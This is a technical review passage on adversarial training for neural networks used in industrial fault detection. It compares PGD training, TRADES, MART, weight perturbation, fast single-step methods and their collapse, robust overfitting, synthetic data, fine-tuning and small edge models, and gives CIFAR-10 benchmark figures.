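Model size has a large effect on how well adversarial training works. Mądry and colleagues kept doubling the size of a small network and found that the loss under attack fell as capacity grew. More recently, Wang, Ye and colleagues used PGD training on CIFAR-10 and gained 4.6 points of clean accuracy and 4.2 points under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, when they moved from ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, to the much wider WideResNet-28-10. Neural networks in industrial plants are often small enough to run on modest hardware, but a network that is just large enough for clean data is probably too small for adversarial training.

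A plant that already has a working network can start adversarial training from its weights. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adversarially fine-tuned large image networks and found that 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the accumulated gradient. Updating only about 5% of the weights gave close to the robust accuracy of updating all of them, and more on one network. These networks had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, so the result may not carry over to a small network trained on one plant's data.

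### Clean inputs, attacked inputs or both

The simplest variant puts the clean inputs back into the loss:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\ell(f(x'), y).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output and λ sets the weight of the attacked input. Goodfellow and colleagues' equal mixture corresponds to λ = 1, and as λ grows the method approaches training on attacked inputs alone. Mądry and colleagues could drop the clean term because the permitted changes include no change at all. The worst-case loss is therefore never lower than the clean loss, so reducing it also limits the clean loss, though only indirectly. Keeping the clean term lets an engineer aim directly for a lower clean loss.

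Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, measured the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. On ResNet-18, the equal mixture raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.3% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.4% to 40.1%. On a wider network, clean accuracy rose by 2.0 points and accuracy under attack fell by 1.3. Their own method trains one copy of the network on clean inputs and another on attacked ones, and periodically averages their weights. They report 89.1% clean accuracy and 46.1% under attack on ResNet-18, better than either plain method on both measures, though the comparison was not independent.

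### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two groups: inputs that the network already gets wrong, and inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

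The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, measures how far the output probabilities q differ from p, and is zero when they are equal. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean data, while the second penalises any difference between the outputs on clean and attacked data, whether or not the answers are right.

The attack changes too, since PGD now maximises the divergence instead of the loss. It cannot start at x, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore begin with a random step with a standard deviation of 0.001.

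The two-sensor example, with weights (2, −1), shows how TRADES differs from PGD training. When the attack moves the readings from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3), the probability of the correct label falls from 0.690 to 0.622. PGD training uses only the attacked point, where the loss is 0.474. TRADES adds β times a divergence of about 0.010 to the clean loss of 0.371, which gives 0.371 + 0.060 = 0.431 when β = 6.

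The updates matter more than the totals that produce them. The table gives the change in each weight per unit of learning rate, and the last column gives the change in the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker can reduce the margin by up to ε times that sum.

| Loss | First weight | Second weight | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | +0.155 | +0.062 | +0.093 |
| PGD training | +0.151 | +0.113 | +0.038 |
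| TRADES, β = 6 | +0.125 | +0.107 | +0.018 |

All three updates raise the model's confidence in the right answer. Clean training does this mostly by enlarging the first weight, which also lets the attacker change the output more. PGD training shrinks the second weight more, because the attack has raised the second reading. The divergence term in TRADES pulls both weights towards zero, so the TRADES update helps the attacker least.

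The example also shows a weakness of TRADES, which is that it trains partly on changes that no attacker would make. The divergence is almost as large (0.009) if the attack moves the readings the other way, to (0.6, 0.1), where the network is more confident in the right label. Which way PGD goes depends on the first random step.

β works as a dial between the two kinds of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with different values and tested it with 20-step PGD. With β = 1 the network reached 87.0% clean and 44.7% robust accuracy, and with β = 5 it reached 81.7% and 50.6%. Up to about 3, each point of clean accuracy given up bought at least a point of robust accuracy, and beyond that it bought less. On the easier MNIST digits, the same range of β hardly affected clean accuracy. A plant's best value therefore depends on how well separated its faults are,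 and the usual β of 6 is only a place to start the search.

The divergence term needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled records, as Zhang and colleagues mention. A plant usually has far more of these than labelled faults.

*Auto-ART* (2026) cites later work showing that TRADES suffers from gradient masking under certain hyperparameters, which makes it look more robust in tests than it is. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) is devoted to this problem.

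### MART

TRADES pulls the clean and attacked outputs together even when the clean output is wrong, which can mean training the network to be consistently wrong. MART, published in 2020, treats misclassified inputs separately. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives its loss as

$$\mathrm{BCE}(f(x'), y) + \beta\,(1 - p_y(x))\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label of the clean input. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is close to zero for a confident correct answer and close to one for a confident mistake, so the divergence counts mainly where the network is already struggling. The usual β is again 6.

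BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) writes out as

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\big).$$

The first part of BCE is the ordinary loss on the attacked input, and the second penalises the strongest wrong label. With only two classes, the probability of the wrong label is one minus that of the right one, so the two parts are equal and BCE is twice the ordinary loss. In the two-sensor example, BCE is 0.948. The divergence is multiplied by 0.31, so its term adds only 0.019. For a detector that distinguishes only "normal" from "attack", MART is therefore close to PGD training with a doubled loss. The penalty on the strongest wrong label can make a difference only when the network has to tell several faults apart.

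### Perturbing the weights as well

Adversarial weight perturbation, AWP, addresses a different problem: a network may resist attacks on its training data and still fail on attacked inputs it has not seen. AWP looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, in the hope that they generalise better:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta + v,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

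After step 3 of the loop, the algorithm changes the weights by v in the direction that *raises* the loss, computes the update at the changed weights, and applies it to the original weights. In each layer, the norm of v may not exceed a small fraction γ of the norm of the layer's weights. In the two-sensor example with γ = 0.01, the worst permitted change raises the loss on the attacked readings from 0.474 to 0.478. This procedure adds about one pass through the network per batch to the K that PGD already needs.

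AWP does not change the attack on the inputs, so it can be combined with PGD training or TRADES, and *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses it with both. Weight averaging, an alternative that takes less computation, keeps a running average of the weights during training. Wang, Ye and colleagues compiled CIFAR-10 results from earlier papers and their own runs. In these results, AWP reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while PGD training with weight averaging reached 49.9% and had 2.4 points higher clean accuracy. The training conditions were not identical, but with so small a gap in robustness, an engineer has little reason to try AWP first.

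### Budgets and weights for individual examples

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack soon after it succeeds. Suppose the attack on the two-sensor classifier has a budget of 0.4 and takes steps of 0.1. Each step removes 0.3 from the margin of 0.8, so the label flips at the third step, where the loss is 0.744. Ordinary PGD takes the fourth step and trains on a loss of 0.913. The friendly version can also continue for a set number of steps after the flip, and this number is an extra hyperparameter.

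Training with the gentler attack improves clean accuracy, but the loss of accuracy under attack varies. In Wang, Mo and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points over PGD training and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 3.9.

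Other methods treat examples near the decision boundary differently from the rest. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) and *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* give these examples more weight, on the grounds that they are the easiest to attack. MMA (2020), by contrast, fits the perturbation budget to each example's distance from the boundary, so that closer examples get a smaller attack.

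Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the premise. They counted a CIFAR-10 image as a boundary example if the network classified it correctly but an attack with a tenth of the budget could fool it. Cutting the budget for these images during training to a tenth, or even zero, hardly affected final robustness, and a suitable reduced budget improved clean accuracy. Cutting it for the other images did serious damage. If this is right, the dispute over boundary examples is mostly about clean accuracy.

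In the same collected CIFAR-10 figures, the two reweighting methods reach 37.7% and 39.6% under AutoAttack and MMA reaches 37.2%, all more than ten points below PGD training with weight averaging. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* reported improved robustness without a loss of standard accuracy. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* says that it focuses mainly on gradient-based attacks, whereas AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

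These budgets are used only in training and don't replace the per-sensor budgets of the threat model. They can help where a normal record and a fault overlap within the full budget, but every test should still use the full budget because the attacker can.

### Several kinds of perturbation at once

A plant may face more than one kind of attacker. One might shift every reading from a substation slightly, while another forges a single sensor by a large amount. If one set of permitted changes contains the other, training on the larger set covers both. Otherwise there are three common ways to combine sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$. The first averages the worst losses:

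$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The second uses only the highest loss, $\max_i \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, and the third picks one perturbation set at random for each batch.

Suppose in the two-sensor example one attacker can change the first reading by 0.2 and another can change the second by 0.3. The worst losses they can cause are 0.513 and 0.474, respectively. If training uses the average loss, 0.494, both attacks influence the update. If it uses the maximum, 0.513, this record trains the network against only the first attacker until the weights have changed enough for the second to do more harm. If it picks an attack at random, only that attack influences the update.

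With n sets, the average and the maximum both require n attacks per batch, so the most compute-intensive part of training grows n-fold. Random choice takes no more computation than a single attack, but the network trains on each kind less often. Multi steepest descent (MSD) approximates the maximum with less computation. It runs one attack and, at each step, tries a move of each kind and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

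Wang, Mo and colleagues compared these approaches on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 128/255. The scores below are percentages for ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, L∞ | AutoAttack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ only | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| Average of both | 85.6 | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| MSD | 82.9 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| Random choice (E-AT) | 72.7 | 35.0 | 55.7 |

Averaging gained 4.3 points under L2 and lost 4.9 under L∞. On the wider network it gained 9.0 and lost only 0.5, which suggests that much of the L∞ loss is due to limited network capacity. The poor result for random choice is weak evidence against that method, because it comes from a single reproduction by researchers with a competing method.

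Wang, Mo and colleagues also average the two AutoAttack scores and call the result "union" robustness. An engineer usually needs the share of inputs that withstand *both* attacks, which can't exceed the lower of the two scores and may be well below it.

### What the gains amount to today

PGD training was a large advance when it appeared. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and the same network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Their MNIST result was for ε = 0.3, a perturbation budget at which FGSM alone reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 6.4%.

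Two years later, TRADES seemed to be another large step. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with β = 6, against 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model, under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031. The method also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, beating the runner-up by 11.4% in the average size of the change needed to fool the network.

Such comparisons are unreliable because the older result usually comes from older training settings. Later papers can also misreport the perturbation budget. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), for example, lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result under the L2 norm, although they used L∞. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) reimplements more than 20 methods in one codebase to keep small implementation differences from influencing the results.

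Wang, Ye and colleagues retrained the three main methods under one protocol, with ε = 8/255, ten attack steps and three runs each. TRADES and MART both used β = 6. These are their CIFAR-10 results in per cent:

| Method | ResNet-18: clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10: clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.9 | 51.8 | 46.7 | 87.5 | 55.8 | 51.0 |
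| TRADES | 79.7 | 52.1 | 47.6 | 85.4 | 57.2 | 51.9 |
| MART | 77.9 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 82.8 | 58.5 | 50.9 |

TRADES's lead over PGD training in robust accuracy has shrunk from 9.6 points to about 0.9, and TRADES lowers clean accuracy by two to three points. Most of the change seems to come from improvements to PGD training, which now reaches 54.4% on WideResNet even under 100-step PGD. MART looks best under ten-step PGD, but its advantage disappears under AutoAttack. With an L2 budget of 128/255 on ResNet-18, PGD training did best on both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The order varied on two harder image sets, and MART led by about a point in one case.

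Results can differ by more than a point even under a common protocol. Wang, Mo and colleagues obtained 44.4% under AutoAttack for PGD training on ResNet-18 with the same dataset and budget, 2.4 points below Wang, Ye and colleagues' figure. This gap is larger than the differences between the three losses. All these results are for photographs, but they give an engineer a sensible order of work: setting the budget correctly, making the network large enough, training it with PGD, and trying another loss only if a specific problem remains.

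| Method | Extra hyperparameter | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | None beyond ε, K and α | As the first attempt and the baseline for everything else |
| Mixed loss | λ, weight of the attacked input | False alarms on clean data are the main cost, and some loss of robustness is acceptable |
| TRADES | β, weight of the divergence | The plant needs an adjustable balance or has many unlabelled records |
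| MART | β, weight of the divergence | There are many fault classes and frequent clean errors, and the gain holds up under AutoAttack |
| Weight perturbation | γ, limit on the change to the weights | Robustness on new data lags behind robustness on training data, and weight averaging has not helped enough |
| Friendly training | Number of steps after the label flips | Full-strength attacks stop the network from learning or cost too much clean accuracy |
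| Per-example budgets | Rule for identifying boundary examples | Some normal and faulty records overlap within the budget |
| Average over attack types | Weight of each type | Several attackers are plausible and the network has capacity to spare |
| Maximum or MSD | None beyond each type's own settings | The weakest point matters more than the average |
| Random choice of type | Probability of each type | The computing budget allows only one attack per batch |

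## Cutting the cost and preventing failed training

PGD training is a sensible first choice, but it repeats the most computationally demanding part of training several times for every update. An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute the gradient for the weights. Each attack step adds another pair of passes, because it uses the input gradient at a new point. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that K-step PGD training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about eleven times as much for ten steps.

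### Where a factor of eleven matters

In a hypothetical fault-diagnosis network with 100,000 weights in fully connected layers, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight and a backward pass about four, so the two together take about 600,000 operations per record. Standard training for 50 epochs (complete passes through the data) on a million records takes 3 × 10¹³ operations. A graphics processor that sustains a modest 10¹² operations per second finishes this in 30 seconds. Training with ten-step PGD takes five and a half minutes on the same processor.

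The measured slowdown is even smaller for small networks. Mendes, in *Exploring the Trade-offs to Train Robust Neural Models*, trained a five-layer network on MNIST in 74 seconds without attacks, and in 193, 346 and 560 seconds with 5, 10 and 20 PGD steps. Training with attacks therefore took 2.6, 4.7 and 7.6 times as long, whereas the K + 1 rule predicts 6, 11 and 21. Loading data and other fixed work probably took up much of the ordinary run. Inference time hardly changed, since the network had the same architecture. A plant therefore needs the extra computing time only during training, unless robustness also requires a larger network.

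Adversarial training on images can take days. Shafahi and colleagues' WideResNet took 780 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 without attacks and 5,418 minutes, almost four days, with seven-step PGD. Hardware and training schedules have improved since, and Pan (2026) reports in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* that PGD training of a ResNet-18 takes about two hours. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the work in a convolutional network grows roughly with the number of pixels. At 224 by 224, a common size for image classifiers, the two-hour run would take about four days.

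Engineers rarely train a network only once. Trying every combination of five budgets, four values of β and three random seeds takes 60 runs. On a single processor, those runs take five and a half hours for the sensor network and about eight months for the image network. Training time is a real obstacle for visual inspection but not for most sensor models, so engineers working on those models have little reason to accept the risks of the shortcuts below.

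### Fewer passes per update

Shafahi and colleagues used the fact that the backward pass for the weights can also supply the input gradient at almost no extra cost. Their "free" adversarial training works as follows:

1. Take a batch and add the current perturbation δ, which starts at zero.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get both gradients.
3. Update the weights, move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the input gradient, and clip it to the budget.
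4. Do this m times on the same batch, then carry δ over to the next batch.
5. Divide the number of epochs by m, so that the total number of updates stays the same.

With m = 8 repeats, the WideResNet trained in 785 minutes and reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. Seven-step PGD training gave 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.5% under the same attack. Increasing m lowers clean accuracy, but too few repeats weaken the defence; with m = 2, accuracy under attack was only 33.4%.

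The perturbation carried over in step 4 was computed for other records. With plant data, it stays within each sensor's budget but may violate constraints that depend on the new record, such as a rate-of-change limit or a mass balance. The algorithm should therefore project it onto the new record's permitted set before using it.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM in *Fast is better than free*. Researchers had largely dismissed the method because networks trained on it failed against PGD. Their version starts from a random δ within the budget instead of the unaltered input, computes one gradient there, takes a step of 1.25ε, clips the result and updates the weights. Each update needs two pairs of forward and backward passes. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, FGSM training from the unaltered input gave 0% accuracy under PGD. With the random start and the longer step, it reached 46.1% in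 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training on the same schedule reached 50.7% in 69 minutes.

Much of the speed in those figures comes from training techniques unrelated to the attack. A learning rate that rises and then falls, combined with half-precision arithmetic, cut seven-step PGD training from 4,966 minutes to 69, although the networks were different. When every method used these techniques, PGD and free training both took about 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, and single-step training took 6.3. An engineer should therefore shorten the schedule before weakening the attack.

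Wong and colleagues also checked that the robustness was genuine in two small MNIST networks, using an exact solver that proves whether any permitted change can alter the label. At ε = 0.1, 96.8% of digits were provably safe after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can collapse partway through a run while the training log looks normal, a failure that Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a case in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had become much more robust.

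FGSM finds the worst permitted change when the loss is linear within the budget, but the collapse destroys that linearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradient at a record and the gradient at a random point nearby. Gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

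A single-step attack can miss a peak in the loss that lies within the perturbation budget. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss along the attack direction is 0.2 + sin(πs), where s is the fraction of the budget used. The slope at s = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to s = 1, where the loss is 0.2, the same as at s = 0. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches s = 0.5, where the loss is 1.2. Single-step training would therefore update the weights as though the attack had done no harm, and the peak would remain.

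Small networks can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. A convolution over a vibration signal could in principle learn a similar filter, so a compact sensor model isn't necessarily safe.

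On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest budget at which single-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the attacks more varied, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that they mainly make the changes to the input smaller, so that the linear approximation holds better. FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy with early stopping, against 45.6% with a random start. Pixel budgets don't convert into sensor budgets, so the safe range for a plant model has to come from tests on that model. This also applies to the Tennessee Eastman experiments with single-step training.

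Pan examined the collapse every 100 batches instead of every epoch. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. He then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but robustness fell by 69 to 77%. Because the loss hardly changes, its gradient does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust average.

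Other papers give different accounts of the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern instead of the informative features of the data. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" examples, whose loss goes down when the attack should raise it, appear before the collapse. These accounts may well describe the same event. Abnormal examples are easy to count because training already computes the loss at the attack's starting point and, for the weight update, at its end point.

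### Preventing the collapse

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies into added noise, extra terms in the loss and adaptive step sizes. A well-known extra term is GradAlign, with which Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalise low gradient alignment directly:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big),$$

where η is a random change within the budget. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255. However, minimising a function of gradients requires differentiating them again, and this made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. By the K + 1 rule, that is roughly the cost of five-step PGD, which leaves little of the original saving.

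Adding noise takes less computation. N-FGSM uses a larger random start and does not clip the result, so some of a plant's training records lie outside the stated perturbation budget and perhaps outside the sensor's physical range.

The other safeguard is to run PGD regularly during training. Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training data and stopped training when that accuracy collapsed. This only partly rescued a failed run, which ended with 38.9% robust and 71.1% clean accuracy, compared with 46.1% and 83.8% for a successful run.

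Pan's method instead repairs a run that starts to fail. Each epoch, it measures ten-step PGD accuracy on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than eight percentage points below its best so far, the method replaces the weights with their running average and continues training. The check adds roughly a tenth to the computation for a single-step epoch, which takes two pairs of forward and backward passes for each of 49,000 training images. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with the resets ended in collapse, whereas two of four without them failed. But Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

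The check is sensitive to both its threshold and the attack it uses. On one seed, a threshold of ten points instead of eight delayed the reset by an epoch. By then the running average had deteriorated too, and the run ended at 7.9% robust accuracy instead of 50.6%. A weak attack can miss a collapse. Three-step PGD measured 86% accuracy on a collapsed network because of gradient masking. Resets also don't fix plain FGSM training, because its running average drifts along with the weights. Pan therefore adds two loss terms that keep the outputs for clean and attacked inputs close together. One collapsed run kept a high validation score throughout, so the finished network still needs a stronger test.

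An eight-point threshold may be too tight if a plant has far fewer than 1,000 validation records. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 records and 5 points with 100. Faults with few examples need a looser threshold or a check on results pooled across faults.

The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Pan took the results for other methods from *FastAT Benchmark*, which he co-wrote. He also helped develop LIET, a single-step method from 2025. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

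| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Multi-step PGD, weight averaging | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 |
| Free | 44.3 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
| Single-step, random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| Single-step, more noise (N-FGSM) | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 |
| Single-step, GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 |
| Single-step, penalty on abnormal examples | 47.4 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
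| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5 | 27.2 | 20.5 |

Averages hide how much results vary between training runs. The random-start result on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 5.3 points across seeds. For the penalty on abnormal examples, the standard deviation is 11.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet, so at least one run must have failed badly, even though the penalty's developers say it can effectively eliminate the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a newer remedy, an adaptive step, but reports that training with this step alone also collapsed at one setting, late in training on CIFAR-100.

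The best fast methods now match PGD with weight averaging on these benchmarks, but they save less time than fast methods used to. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that, compared with plain FGSM training on CIFAR-100, PGD with weight averaging takes 3.39 times as long and LIET takes 1.13 times as long. Training three times faster is worthwhile for a four-day image run, but not for a five-minute sensor run, where the few minutes saved don't justify relying on a check that can miss a collapse.

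### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has its own, slower problem. According to the summary in *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that a network can keep improving on attacked training data while its accuracy on attacked test data stalls or falls. The attack still works, but what the network learns from it no longer carries over to new records. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found evidence that the two kinds of overfitting are separate. With GradAlign, FGSM training ran for 200 epochs without a collapse, but training for more than 30 epochs slightly reduced robustness on test data.

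The standard procedure already includes the simplest remedy, early stopping on robust validation accuracy. Clean accuracy doesn't reliably show when to stop because it can keep rising after robustness has peaked. Neighbouring sliding windows share most of their readings, so a random split puts near-copies of the training records into the validation set and hides the overfitting. Each production run or simulated fault run should therefore go entirely into either the training set or the validation set.

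Weight averaging adds to this. In the table above, it raised the accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, although the benchmark's protocol already picks the best epoch by validation accuracy under attack. After each update the algorithm computes

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{\theta} + (1-\tau)\,\theta,$$

and the plant runs the averaged weights $\bar{\theta}$. It costs almost nothing, which makes it the first thing to add to plain PGD training.

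Weight averaging can fail if τ is too large for the dataset or the batch normalisation statistics are outdated. Pan's value of τ = 0.9995 averages over roughly the last 2,000 updates. With batches of 128, that is about five epochs on CIFAR-10 but 40 epochs on a plant dataset of 6,400 records, where a smaller τ makes more sense. The stored batch normalisation statistics belong to the original weights, not the averaged ones. Pan found that averaged weights with outdated statistics scored no better than chance, and he recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images before testing the weights.

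### Extra data and simulators

More training data also reduce robust overfitting. Zhao and colleagues list two sources: real unlabelled records and artificial ones from generative models. To use unlabelled records, engineers usually train an ordinary network on the labelled data, use it to label the rest, and then run adversarial training on both sets. Any wrong labels from the ordinary network enter the training data, so this works best where that network is already accurate.

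Diffusion models generate the artificial images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image of a requested class. The requested class serves as the label, so the number of labelled images is limited only by computing time.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They used these formulas to choose a configuration that reached 74% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about three points above the previous best. In the comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues, PGD training without extra data reached 51% on a WideResNet, though with a smaller network and far less computation.

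The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small test, people's accuracy also levelled off at about that point, because some permitted changes alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Plant data has the same limit where normal and faulty records overlap within the budget, because extra data cannot separate them.

Real faults are scarce in most plants, but a process simulator could produce as many labelled examples as an engineer wants. The image results are only an analogy here, because the two kinds of artificial data have different errors. A diffusion model imitates the real data it was trained on, so it is unreliable for faults the plant has never recorded. A simulator can produce such faults, but its data will reflect any errors the modeller made in its equations. If the simulated pressure is always 10 kPa too high after a valve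 sticks, more runs will repeat the error, and adversarial training with a budget of 8 kPa will not cover it.

Based on that comparison, an engineer can check a simulator in advance by feeding it the real plant's recorded inputs, subtracting its outputs from the recorded ones, and comparing the differences with each sensor's budget. If the differences are well below the budget, simulated faults are plausible training data, but if they exceed it, the simulator needs calibration first. The decisive test is whether adding simulated records raises robust accuracy on *real* faults kept out of training. If there are too few real faults to measure this, the benefit remains unconfirmed.

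### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Starting adversarial training from a trained network can reduce the number of epochs needed, which matters most for large image models and for retraining during operation. Full fine-tuning updates every weight with the usual PGD loop. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights and trains small matrices added alongside them.

The sparse method of Wang and colleagues adds nothing to the network and updates only about 5% of its weights. It selects those weights by the gradients they accumulate over one epoch of adversarial training. Their results are for ViT-B, an image network with 85 million weights, and their memory and time figures are for CIFAR-10.

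| Fine-tuning | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet | Peak memory | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 41.2% | 14.9% | 6.55 GiB | 1.12 s |
| LoRA | 38.6% | 4.9% | 6.13 GiB | 1.63 s |
| Sparse | 41.6% | 14.3% | 5.58 GiB | 1.11 s |

Sparse fine-tuning saves about 15% of the memory but almost no time, since the backward pass still computes every gradient. LoRA was slower than updating all the weights, and it lost most of its robustness on Tiny-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues think robustness drops like this when the new task is very different from the pretraining data. If they are right, the same could happen when LoRA is used to adapt a network pretrained on photographs to X-ray images of welds.

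The weights to fine-tune have to be chosen using attacked data. When Wang and colleagues picked the 5% by their gradients on clean data, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 25.4%, compared with 44.4% using attacked data. Even with full fine-tuning, ViT-B reached only 41.2% under AutoAttack, below the 46.7% that Wang, Ye and colleagues obtained with a much smaller ResNet-18. Before adversarial fine-tuning, these networks had high clean accuracy from pretraining on clean photographs, but no robustness.

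### Small networks for edge devices

A network that runs on a camera or beside a PLC may have to fit into a few megabytes, while adversarial training generally works better with more capacity. Robust distillation addresses this by moving the large network into the training phase. An engineer first trains a large robust network, the teacher. The small network, or student, then learns to give the teacher's clean output even under attack. A typical loss is

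$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f_S(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x')\big),$$

where $f_S$ is the student, $f_T$ the teacher and x′ an input attacked to fool the student. This resembles TRADES with the teacher's output in place of the network's own clean output. The teacher's outputs on clean records never change, so the engineer can compute them once and store them. Each update then costs about as much as PGD training of the student alone.

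Pruning removes weights or whole channels from a large network, usually followed by more adversarial training. The common rule of removing the smallest weights looks risky for robustness. In ViT-B, only 5.3% of the largest 5% of weights were also among the 5% most important for robustness, about what chance would give. Setting those important weights to zero cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while removing a random 5% left it at 39.5%. Gradients on attacked data are therefore a better guide than size to which weights can be removed. Removing whole channels is more likely to speed up the network on a standard processor than removing scattered weights.

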